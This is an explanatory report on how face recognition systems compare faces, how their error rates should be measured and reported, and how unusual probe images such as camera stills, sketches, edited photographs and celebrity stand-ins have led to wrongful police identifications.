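# Face recognition on images it was not tested on: how it fails, and how its error rates should be measured and reported

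## How face recognition compares faces, and the errors it can make

Face recognition software estimates how alike two images of faces are, and from that whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owner, and airports use it to check travellers against their documents. Police forces use it to look for an unknown person among photographs of known people. British forces ran 252,798 such searches on stored images in 2024, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. Today's best systems make very few mistakes on clear, posed photographs. But police often have a blurred camera still, a sketch or an edited picture, and a system that does well on passport photographs may do much worse on these.

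The image that a user submits is the probe image. The system compares it with one or more reference images, each a stored photograph of a known person. All the reference images that a search runs against make up the reference database. (Researchers call it a gallery. In live use, where the probes are passers-by on camera, police call it a watchlist.)

### From photograph to score

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), which argues for abolishing face recognition, notes that the parts of these systems keep improving while the overall design stays much the same. Its figures for a common type of system, named after ArcFace, a 2018 training method, make it possible to follow one image through the system.

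A surveillance frame holds about two million pixel values. A neural network called a detector locates the face and marks five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. If the detector finds no usable face, the software has nothing to compare, and testers record a failure to extract. Otherwise, the software rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall on fixed positions. This step, called alignment, produces a square image of 112 by 112 pixels. A second neural network turns that image into a list of 512 numbers called the face's embedding (vendors and testers also say "template").

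The system computes an embedding for every reference image when that image enters the database, and keeps it. Storage is cheap: *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system with a face recognition component, puts it at about 2 kilobytes per face. A search then needs only one new embedding, for the probe, and a great many quick comparisons. *City Sentinel* uses the most common formula for these, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

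$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The score depends only on the directions of the two embeddings, not their lengths. For example, if each embedding had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be at right angles and score 0.

$S$ is the similarity score. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two images show the same person. The 512 numbers also have no individual meanings that a reviewer could inspect. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) points out that the network blends all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into one embedding, which makes it hard to tell which cues produced a match.

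The system treats two images as a match if their score is at or above a threshold, $T$, which somebody has to choose. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35, chosen by experiment, and POST gives 0.6 for some live police systems. A score has meaning only within the model that produced it, so the higher threshold does not show that the police systems are stricter. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when embeddings from two different networks are compared directly, the scores separate same-person from different-person pairs no better than chance, and the right person comes first in under 1% of searches. A fairly simple mathematical conversion between the two sets of embeddings restores most of the lost accuracy, so the networks encode similar information in different coordinates. An agency that changes to a new model therefore has to recompute or convert its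 stored embeddings and choose its threshold again.

### What training does, and where it stops

Training on very many labelled photographs teaches a network to give two photographs of the same person embeddings that lie close together. An older method takes three images at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer together than a mismatched pair by a set margin. A second family of methods, which Kim and colleagues describe as dominant today, gives each person in the training set their own direction, called the class centre. As *ExpFace* (2025) explains, these methods scale embeddings and centres to length 1, so only the angles between them matter. ArcFace then adds a fixed margin $m$ to the angle $\theta$ between an image and its own person's centre, so the penalty depends on $\cos(\theta + m)$ instead of $\cos\theta$.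 This makes every image count as further from its centre than it is. The network can reduce the penalty only by packing each person's images more tightly than correct sorting alone would require, which leaves gaps between people.

All of this applies only to the training images. WebFace42M, a large public training set, has 42 million images of 2 million people, collected from the web. It presumably includes few pencil sketches or night-time frames from ceiling cameras. If a training set has no sketches, for example, training never pulls a person's sketch towards that person's photograph or pushes it away from anyone else's.

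A system can still work on a kind of image it was not trained on. Networks do generalise, and they have to, since most people in a police search do not appear in the training set. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of this technology, attributes a growing tolerance of bad lighting and awkward poses to the move to deep networks. By then, a few algorithms could match side views to frontal photographs. But the training objective does not guarantee that a network will work on a new kind of image, so its performance there has to be measured. The basic design also has no way to flag an image as unfamiliar. The network converts any square of pixels that passes the detector and any quality check into 512 numbers, which the system then uses to compute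 a score.

Further training on the new kind of image can help. Kim and colleagues call it crucial for new domains, particularly where one image is of much lower quality than the other, but warn that retraining the whole network risks erasing abilities it already had. Users of commercial systems rarely have this option. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), customers usually do not train the software on their own images, and the installed software does not change until the next upgrade.

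### One comparison, or a search through a database

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches a database of $N$ reference images for matches to one probe image and returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring reference images in order of score.

The list can include the right person only if that person is in the database. A search is called mated if the database has an image of the person in the probe, and non-mated if it doesn't. A test must include both kinds. Academic benchmarks have often used only mated searches, which NIST criticised in 2019, noting that real applications where everyone is in the database are rare. NIST gave a cruise ship, where every passenger is on file, as one example of such an application. A detective searching with a still from a camera can't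 assume that the person is in the database.

If the system applies a threshold, a non-mated search returns only candidates that score at or above it, and ideally returns none. If the system applies no threshold, the search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the top 50, whatever their scores. All of these candidates are wrong, including the one ranked first.

Investigators accept this because a poor or old photograph of the right person can get a low score and still be the highest in the database, as NIST saw in thousands of its mugshot searches. A threshold would have discarded those results, but a human reviewer may recover them. In NIST's scheme, investigative search therefore has a threshold of zero, and a person always reviews the list. POST describes a similar process for retrospective search in the UK, in which a stored image is searched after an event. The system lists the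 most similar images and an operator checks them. A live system scanning thousands of passers-by instead needs a threshold high enough that most people trigger no alert.

NIST notes that low similarity scores come from poor images of the same face as well as from different faces, so a low score does not prove that two images show different people.

### The error rates

For 1:1 comparisons there are two ways to be wrong. The false match rate (FMR) covers different people whom the system treats as one, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) covers one person whom it treats as two:

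$$\text{FMR}(T) = \frac{\text{different-person comparisons scoring at or above } T}{\text{all different-person comparisons}}$$

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\text{same-person comparisons scoring below } T}{\text{all same-person comparisons}}$$

Identification has its own pair, which counts searches where the first pair counts comparisons. Grother and colleagues define the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) as follows, where $R$ is the number of top candidates that somebody examines:

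$$\text{FPIR}(N,T) = \frac{\text{non-mated searches with one or more candidates at or above } T}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

$$\text{FNIR}(N,R,T) = \frac{\text{mated searches with the right person outside the top } R \text{ or below } T}{\text{all mated searches}}$$

The true positive identification rate, or hit rate, is the remainder:

$$\text{TPIR}(N,R,T) = 1 - \text{FNIR}(N,R,T)$$

A failure to extract counts as a miss in a mated search, as does a software crash, so a system cannot improve its FNIR by declining difficult images. A non-mated search that returns wrong candidates counts once toward FPIR, however many it returns. NIST has a separate measure, selectivity, for the average number of wrong candidates per search. Wrong candidates in *mated* searches do not count toward FPIR. If the right person scores below the threshold and a stranger scores above it, the search is recorded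 as one miss and no false positive, even though it gave an investigator the stranger's name.

Older literature uses other terms for the same quantities. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, write "false accept rate" for FMR, "verification rate" for one minus FNMR, "false alarm rate" for FPIR and "detection and identification rate" for TPIR. They also treat search without a threshold as the limiting case of search with one, where the threshold is minus infinity and the false alarm rate is 1.

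An invented example shows how the error rates change. A system searches a database of 100,000 clear frontal photographs and returns at most 50 candidates per search. A tester runs 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches with clear probes, then records the results at two thresholds and, for comparison, with no threshold.

| Threshold | Mated searches that return the right person | TPIR | FNIR | Non-mated searches that return anybody | FPIR |
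|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 960 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 120 | 12.0% |
| 0.60 | 890 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 8 | 0.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 removes 112 false alarms but also loses 70 correct identifications. The software and the scores are the same in every row. In the 70 lost identifications, the right person scored between the two thresholds, as did the best wrong candidate in each of the 112 searches. No setting lowers both errors at once, because a threshold that rejects more strangers also rejects more of the right people whose photographs scored low.

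The choice of threshold therefore depends on the harm each kind of error does and who is available to check the results. Grother and colleagues describe a passport office that screens 10,000 applications a day for fraud. If its staff can review ten cases an hour, the office might aim for an FPIR of 0.024, which comes to 240 alarms a day, or ten an hour around the clock.

### Why "99% accurate" means nothing by itself

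A vendor could truthfully advertise the invented system as 99% accurate using the setting at either end of the table. With no threshold, it returns the right person in 99% of mated searches, but it also returns a list of wrong people for every probe whose subject is not in the database. With a threshold of 0.60, it correctly returns nobody in just over 99% of non-mated searches, but it misses one enrolled person in nine.

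Combining all searches into one accuracy figure does not help, because the figure depends on the mix of mated and non-mated searches the tester chose. At a threshold of 0.60, the same system gives the right result in about 98% of searches if nine in ten are non-mated, but in 90% if nine in ten are mated.

Published claims often have this defect. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a trade press article, gives an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001 for the vendor NEC, and restates it as correct identification "99.85 percent of the time". The restatement holds only for mated searches at that threshold, and neither sentence gives the database size or the kind of image. A UK Home Office factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), states that a search of the Police National Database found the right person, if present, in 99% of searches "at the settings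 used by the police". This figure is a TPIR, but the factsheet does not give the threshold, the length of the candidate list, the kind of probe image or the FPIR. Its figures for live recognition are better specified, with an 89% chance of identifying somebody on the watchlist and at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert, for a watchlist of 10,000 images. Readers cannot rank the two systems by the 99% and the 89%, because the figures come from different tasks at different settings.

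A reported error rate has to include the size of the database, because each added reference image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for this relation. The report also has to include the kind of image tested, because a rate measured on posed portraits may not hold for other images.

When hit rates are near 100%, a large relative increase in misses can look small. If TPIR falls from 98.5% to 97%, for example, the miss rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%. For this reason, Grother and colleagues report miss rates instead of hit rates.

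### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train, tune or test a system and the images it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is an image of a kind that was absent or rare in those earlier sets. The effect depends on which set lacked that kind of image. If the training set lacked it, the embeddings may be poor. If the threshold was chosen using other kinds of images, the embeddings may be good enough but the threshold wrong for them. If only the test set lacked it, the system may work well, but its published error rates are not evidence that it does.

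Shift can raise both error rates at once. Suppose the tester repeats the invented test with blurred stills as probes and leaves the threshold at 0.60. The system might now return the right person in 610 mated searches and produce a false alarm in 25 non-mated searches. FNIR would rise from 11% to 39% and FPIR from 0.8% to 2.5%. Changing the threshold could then lower one rate only by raising the other.

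Real systems may not behave exactly this way. Poor image quality lowers the scores of matching pairs, which can cause more misses, but it may not reduce false alarms. Grother and colleagues list blur among the possible causes of high false match rates. They also say that when image properties change and the threshold does not, both FNIR and FPIR will usually change. System owners therefore cannot count on a fixed threshold to give the same FPIR on every kind of image.

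A face comparison uses two images, so the shift can affect the probe, the reference image or both, whereas most other image classifiers take one image at a time. NIST's 2019 test covered several of these combinations. NIST searched mugshots against other mugshots, which involved no mismatch. It also searched webcam pictures against mugshots, where the probe differed in quality, and side views against frontal mugshots, where the probe differed in angle. In a further test, NIST searched unposed photographs from the internet against others of the same sort, so neither image was a controlled portrait.

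A shift in the reference image is easier to miss than one in the probe, because the person running the search looks mainly at the probe. POST mentions old or low-resolution custody photographs as a source of problems in British police systems. A bad reference image is compared in every search of the database until somebody replaces it, while a bad probe affects only one search. When both images are unusual, they may also be unusual in the same way. Grother and colleagues report false positives when two faces have similar thick-framed glasses or are covered by hair in similar patterns. A test condition such as "low-resolution still" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the kind of reference image the still will be compared with.

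## Listing the images a system is given in use

A test covers only the conditions that somebody has listed, so a tester's first job is to list the kinds of images that users submit and the kinds of reference images they search against. Each kind becomes a test condition with its own error rates.

The table below lists kinds of image that come up in police work. One of these, the stand-in, is a photograph of someone else, such as a celebrity, who a witness or officer thinks looks like the suspect. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law found that US police had run face recognition searches using stand-ins, sketches and edited images.

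The second column shows whether the shift is in the probe, the reference image, or the relation between them, such as the years between two good photographs. The third gives the most likely error, which is a starting guess until the test has measured it. The last column uses NIST's public testing as its main standard of comparison.

| Kind of input | What has shifted | Error it mainly raises | Do standard tests cover it? |
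|---|---|---|---|
| Still from a security or doorbell camera | Probe: few pixels, steep angle, poor light | Misses | Partly; NIST's webcam pictures and side views come closest |
| Phone photograph of a screen | Probe: the still's defects plus glare and colour distortion | Misses | No |
| Social media picture with a filter | Probe: software has smoothed or reshaped the face | Misses | Partly; NIST searched unposed internet photographs, but not filters as a separate condition |
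| Old photograph | Relation: years between the two images | Misses | Yes, for mugshots |
| Sketch | Probe: a drawing of what a witness remembers | Misses and wrong candidates | No |
| Edited image | Probe: somebody has added or replaced part of the face | Misses and wrong candidates | No, apart from separate tests on blends of two faces |
| Stand-in image | Relation: the probe shows somebody other than the suspect | Wrong candidates | No |
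| Relative or twin | Relation: two people really do look alike | False matches | Twins in a separate NIST test; other relatives rarely |
| Poor reference image | Reference: low resolution, heavy compression | Misses, in every search for that person | Rarely as a separate condition |
| Photograph the suspect took from somebody else | Relation: between the probe and the suspect | None; the match is correct and the conclusion wrong | No |

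The errors in the third column are less distinct in a police search, because a search without a threshold still returns a list of other people when it misses the right person.

### From video to "93% match": the Robert Dillon case

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon for it. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town.

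Dillon is now suing the city, two officers and the local sheriff with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The fullest account of the case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which is one side's account, not a court's finding. Much of it rests on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet show from its own knowledge. The table traces the image from the camera to the score and marks the claims made on information and belief.

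| Stage | What happened to the image | Basis in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The restaurant's camera recorded the suspect | Police reports describe the footage |
| Phone photographs | An officer took two photographs with his phone. The face in them is low in resolution, partly in shadow and turned from the camera | Stated as fact |
| | The photographs show a computer screen playing the footage | Information and belief |
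| Bulletin | The lead investigator sent images of the suspect to nearby police agencies | Stated as fact |
| | He sent the phone photographs, although he had the footage | Information and belief |
| Search | A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the images through face recognition | The investigator's notes |
| | The sergeant did not check their quality first | Information and belief |
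| Reported score | The sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon | The investigator's notes |

If the allegations are right, the software was given a photograph of a screen, taken without controlling the angle or the light. A department that had tested its system only on stills exported from video files would have had no error rate for such an image. An officer could have avoided the degradation by exporting the frames. Older footage might also have shown the suspect more clearly, since the restaurant's manager had said he was a regular, but the ACLU alleges that nobody looked for it.

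The lawyers believe that more information was lost at the last step, when the sergeant did not pass on how many candidates the search returned, what the others scored, or that the probe was poor. The investigator was left with one name and a percentage that was not a probability. It isn't clear which software produced the percentage. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, named FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for agencies across the state. The amended version mentions only an unnamed face recognition database and no longer lists that sheriff as a defendant. Without the name of the software, an outsider cannot look up its test results or find out what 93 means on its scale.

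The investigator then had a colleague show the manager six photographs, including one of Dillon. She had been working that night but was busy and had not heard everything the suspect said to the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The ACLU argues that her identification added no independent evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video, and the police chose the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon, so he was likely to look most like the man she remembered.

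Evidence in Dillon's favour was available. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date, and he says he told the investigator about a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93% but left out the plate reader evidence and the scar. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024.

The complaint can't establish that the bad photograph caused the false match. If the real offender had no image in the database, even a perfect photograph of him would have returned only strangers, possibly including Dillon. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to search clear and degraded images of the same people, both with and without their reference images in the database.

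### When the stored image fails

Bad reference images are easy to overlook. When Police Scotland charges people, it uploads their photographs to the Police National Database, which forces across the UK search. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025), written with Scotland's police inspectorate, found that a "sizeable portion" of the force's custody images from 2019 to 2024 were not searchable there.

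Police Scotland blamed a software fault that made the images smaller at capture than the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes. Further compression then left them unfit for face search. The Commissioner urged extreme caution about any attempt to reverse the compression, because an image that was not fully restored might be unreliable. Police Scotland told the BBC that it already knew of the problem and was working on image quality (*Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software*).

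A person whose only custody image is unsearchable is on file as far as the police know, but a search cannot find them. Suppose, for illustration, that a system returns the right person in 95% of mated searches in a test where every reference image is searchable. If a fifth of the people on file have no searchable image, the rate in use falls to 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, even with the same software and probes. A tester can catch this by drawing a random sample of stored images, checking how many the system can search, and counting the rest as misses.

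The review also reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the Police National Database in 2023–24, and that 57 of them (1.5%) produced a match or lead. The hit rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 3,813 people had an image in the database. Some searches may have failed because the custody image was unsearchable, the probe was poor, or the police had never photographed the suspect.

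Face recognition can succeed on unusual images. In one of the review's successful cases, officers matched a picture from a suspect's messaging app to a custody photograph more than 20 years old.

### A correct match to the wrong man

In May 2025 a man on the dating app Skout sent sexual messages and two photographs of somebody else to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), an investigation by the Florida Trib, reports that investigators ran a search on the photographs and found the man in them, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager whom the reporters call Nick. Jacksonville deputies arrested him six days after the conversation ended. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but the arrest had cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees.

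The claim that police used face recognition rests on Nick's memory of what investigators told him, and the sheriff's office did not answer the reporters' questions. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* goes further, stating that the photographs came from Nick's Facebook page and that police searched them in FACESNXT, the current name for FACES. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy in charge is not on the prosecutors' list of officers with doubtful credibility. The prosecutors' spokesman said they generally list officers for offences such as dishonesty, not for mistakes.

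On this account, the software made no mistake. The probe showed Nick and the search returned him, so a tester would record a correct identification. A more accurate system would have returned him too. The error was assuming that the person in the photographs had sent them. Investigators could have tested that assumption with account records, but the reporters found no evidence that they had asked for any before the arrest. The photographs also didn't match the sender's profile picture.

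No accuracy test can catch this error, but an inventory can record how often the risk arises. For each probe, it should include why the police believe the image shows the person they want. Footage of the offence is a strong reason, while a picture the suspect supplied is a weak one.

Nick's impersonator was deceiving a person rather than the software. In a deliberate attack on the software, someone chooses or alters an image to make it fail, whereas unintended shift comes from ordinary cameras, habits and mistakes. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs therefore do not predict how well the system will perform against an attacker.

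### Sampling from search logs

The best source for the inventory is the log of past searches. The tester should draw a random sample from all the searches that users attempted over a recent period, such as a year, including those where the software found no usable face and those that produced no useful result. Asking investigators for typical examples is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember the searches that solved a case. A single case can add many near-identical pictures to the log, so the tester should count cases as well as searches for each kind of image. Users of the Police National Database, for example, can submit up to 50 images in one bulk search.

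Two people then label each sampled probe independently, using written definitions and without seeing whom the search returned. They need the case file as well as the image. Once an officer has cropped a photograph of a screen, it may look like any other bad still, and only the file shows how it was made. Useful things to record are:

- the original source, and each step between it and the search (export, screenshot, phone photograph, messaging app, editing)
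- the number of pixels between the eyes, the angle of the face, the lighting, and anything covering the face
- the kind and age of the reference images in the database
- the reason for thinking that the image shows the person sought.

Recording each defect in a separate field matters because defects often occur together. The ACLU's complaint lists low resolution, bad exposure, shadow, a turned face and partial covering among the factors that make a search less reliable, and alleges that combinations are worse. A single label such as "camera still" would not show which defects an image combines.

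A random sample can miss rare kinds altogether. If a kind of image makes up a share $p$ of searches, the chance that a random sample of $n$ searches contains none of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 300 searches has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of image that makes up 1% of all searches. FACES handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, so such images would come up about 80 times a month there and might still be absent from the sample. The tester should therefore also search the request forms for words such as "sketch", "edited" and "lookalike". Cases found this way belong on the list of conditions, but the tester should leave them out when estimating shares, because they weren't drawn at random.

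Many agencies will not have the logs. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland deletes a probe image within 48 hours if the search finds no match, but keeps it with the case if the search is successful. A sample of the remaining images would therefore come mostly from successful searches. The force also keeps no record of requests that supervisors reject.

In that situation the simplest remedy is to start recording now. Operators could fill in the fields above at the time of each search, before any deletion, for three months, say. The description can be kept after the image is deleted, which also reduces the privacy problem. Meanwhile, old case files and interviews with operators can help complete the list of kinds of image, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

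Until the tester knows what share of searches comes from each condition, they should report each condition separately rather than give a single overall rate. Suppose a system misses 5% of people in clear portraits and 40% in camera stills. Its overall miss rate is 12% if stills make up a fifth of searches and 33% if they make up four fifths. Without a log, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the system's actual miss rate.

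## Sketches, edited images and photographs of somebody else

Police have run face recognition searches with photographs of somebody else, faces that a detective or a program had partly invented, and drawings of what a witness remembered. Unlike a blurred camera still of the suspect, each of these probe images includes a guess about the suspect's face, and the software cannot distinguish the guess from the evidence.

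### The Georgetown study

Clare Garvie's 2019 study for Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology remains a main source on these searches. Garvie used police manuals, training slides and vendor documents, some of which the centre obtained by suing the New York Police Department (NYPD), and notes from a 2018 talk by a detective in the NYPD's Facial Identification Section. Such records are good evidence that the section used and recommended a technique, but they give little idea of how often it did so or how often the technique led to the right person.

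Vice's *Police Are Feeding Celebrity Photos into Facial Recognition Software to Solve Crimes* describes a case from April 2017, when a shop camera in New York recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and a search with the still returned nothing useful. One detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the detectives found clear photographs of Harrelson on Google and searched with those instead. From the candidate list, they picked somebody they believed was the man in the still, and officers eventually arrested him for petty theft. The detectives' unit also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

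Garvie doesn't claim that the man arrested for the beer theft was innocent, and she accepts that many people arrested after questionable searches may have committed the crimes. But one arrest doesn't show how often searches using a celebrity's photograph succeed, and a police department has little reason to include the failed ones in a presentation.

The New York detectives also edited probes before searching them. According to the records, they had:

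- pasted a closed mouth over an open one, in one example using lips from a Google search for "Black Male Model"
- replaced closed or averted eyes with open ones from the web
- copied the visible half of a face and mirrored it to make the other half
- built a left cheek and an entire chin with a photo editor's cloning tool
- merged photographs of two similar-looking people into one "virtual probe".

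The NYPD and other agencies also had 3D modelling software, which turns a face towards the camera and fills in the hidden parts using an average face.

At least half a dozen US departments allowed searches on sketches, and their guidance conflicted. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told its officers that they could use artists' renderings, while the Los Angeles County sheriff's office told users in its guide to submit a photograph of a real person. The Pinellas County sheriff's office in Florida, which runs FACES, doubted that sketches would work but permitted them. The New York detective said that "sketches do not work". Vendors also disagreed. Cognitec, a German company, advertised its software for use on sketches, whereas SAFR, another vendor, tells customers that a forensic sketch is highly unlikely to produce a match in any system.

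The police guidance dates from 2019 or earlier, and agencies may have changed it since. A tester should ask for the current policy and compare it with the search log, because a written ban doesn't prove that nobody runs such searches.

The NYPD stated in a 2012 memo that a possible match is not a positive identification and that officers must take further steps before an arrest. The department counted 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and 5 misidentifications from its searches between October 2011 and April 2017. The low number of misidentifications is reassuring only if the department noticed its mistakes. The figures also don't separate stand-ins and edited images from ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether searches using them were less accurate.

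Garvie objects that the memo did not specify what the further steps should be or how independent of the search they should be. In one case, officers texted a witness a single photograph, asked "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest based on the answer. A proper photo lineup would be better, but it would have the same weakness as the one in the Dillon case, because the search has already picked out a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) notes that there is little if any research on how accurate witnesses are in this situation.

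### Searching for a celebrity's nearest neighbours

When the probe shows Woody Harrelson, the software ranks everyone in the database by similarity to him. The suspect's face does not affect the ranking, so the method works only if the suspect happens to rank near the top.

Suppose the database holds a million people and the detective has a good eye for faces. The suspect really is among the 1% of people most similar to the celebrity, but could be anywhere within that 1%, which contains 10,000 people. A list of 200 has room for one in fifty of them, so it contains the suspect about 2% of the time. In general, if the suspect is equally likely to be anywhere among the closest share $q$ of $N$ people, the chance that a list of $L$ candidates contains him is

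$$P = \frac{L}{qN} \qquad \text{for } L \le qN$$

The table applies this to a million people and a list of 200.

| The suspect is somewhere among the closest | Number of people | Chance that the list contains him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 100% |

These figures assume that the suspect is in the database. If the chance of that is only one in two, they all halve.

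A list of 200 people picked at random would contain the suspect 0.02% of the time. In the 1% case, the detective's judgment therefore improves the odds a hundredfold, but the search still fails 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on the size of the database. Among 10,000 people, the closest 1% is 100 people, so a list of 200 would include them all. A department could have real successes with a small county database and then find that the method stops working on a state one.

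The candidates at the top of the list may not look much like the suspect to the software either. Suppose that the suspect scores 0.25 with the celebrity and the top candidate scores 0.40. Each man's embedding then has a part that points in the celebrity's direction and a remainder that doesn't. If the two remainders have nothing to do with each other, they contribute nothing on average, and the score between suspect and candidate averages

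$$0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.10$$

For comparison, *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports that, with ArcFace, two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. So the suspect and the top candidate are barely more alike than two strangers. In practice the remainders may be related, for example if both men have a beard and the celebrity doesn't, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

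A human reviewer has to choose from the list, but can compare the candidates only with the original still, which was too poor for the software.

All this is easy to test. A tester could show volunteers poor stills of people who are in the database, ask which celebrity each one resembles, search the database with a good photograph of that celebrity, and record where the person in the still comes in the ranking. A search that finds a perfect match for the celebrity instead has failed, even though the system made no error.

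### Edited and AI-generated faces

In an edited image, part of the face belongs to the suspect, but the network blends the pasted parts into the same embedding. A pasted mouth that resembles a stranger's can raise the stranger's score just as a real resemblance would. Garvie gives the example of an image in which 60% of the face is the suspect's and the system reports a possible match with 95% confidence. The investigator will probably assume the 95% applies to the suspect.

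Merging two people's photographs carries a risk of its own. Suppose that the merged face's embedding pointed exactly halfway between those of the two people, who score $s$ with each other. The merged face would then score

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

with each of them. For two typical strangers, with $s = 0.04$, this comes to 0.72, about what two ordinary photographs of one person score in Cooper and Farid's data. Merging pixels doesn't average embeddings this neatly, so real scores should usually be lower. But the calculation shows how somebody could become a strong match because a detective borrowed their forehead.

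Cropping or brightening a still adds no facial features from another source, but it may change the scores, so it needs testing too. A policy can separate these edits from more serious ones by asking whether any facial detail in the probe comes from something other than the original image. Under that rule, using 3D software to fill in a hidden cheek is in the same category as pasting in a mouth.

Generative AI now lets anyone invent facial features in this way. In January 2026 a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. Social media users asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. The mask hid the lower half of his face, so Grok generated a plausible substitute. Somebody put the result through a reverse image search, and people online wrongly named the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

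To measure how closely such reconstructions match the real face, Cooper and Farid used press photographs of 91 US senators in face masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average ArcFace scores were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini, about midway between the scores for two different people and those for two photographs of the same person. They also set thresholds to give chosen false match rates and counted how many reconstructions failed to match the correct senator. As a check, they repeated this with AdaFace, a more recent recognition network.

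| FMR at the threshold | Reconstructions that fail to match, ArcFace | Reconstructions that fail to match, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

Ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person almost never failed to match, even at the strictest threshold. The last row is less certain than the others because its one-in-a-million threshold comes from extending a fitted bell curve well beyond the data. Cooper and Farid set the thresholds using 400 faces, which make fewer than 80,000 pairs.

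More than 80% of the reconstructions still match at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, but in a database of a million people, about 1,000 strangers would also score above the threshold, which makes the result less useful as a lead. Senators are also an easy case, since the AI models may have been trained on many photographs of them. Much of the score presumably comes from the eyes and forehead, which are real. Recognition systems built for masked faces can already compare those features with a database, so police can search the photograph without reconstructing the covered part of the face, but the experiment didn't compare the two methods.

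It also measured only misses. Nobody searched the reconstructed faces against a database of strangers, so the results give no rate for the error in the Grove case, where an invented face led to a real person who was not involved.

The reconstructions also vary from one attempt to the next. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the scores against the real portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. An investigator who keeps generating faces until a search returns someone plausible is running many searches and reporting only one. A log should therefore record every version, including those that produced no plausible match.

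### Sketches lose information twice

How a sketch was made matters more for a test than how it looks. An artist makes a viewed sketch by copying a photograph of the person, and a forensic sketch by working from a witness's description without ever having seen the person. A composite is a face assembled on a computer from ready-made parts, in police work usually also from a description.

Making a forensic sketch loses information about the face. The witness may have seen the face for only a few seconds, has forgotten some of it, and must describe the rest in words that the artist then interprets. If the witness can't recall the suspect's jaw, the sketch will still show one. Comparing the sketch with a photograph loses more information, because pencil lines and skin produce very different pixels and the network probably learned from photographs. Only this second loss affects viewed sketches,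 so results on them are at best an upper limit on the accuracy police can expect from forensic sketches.

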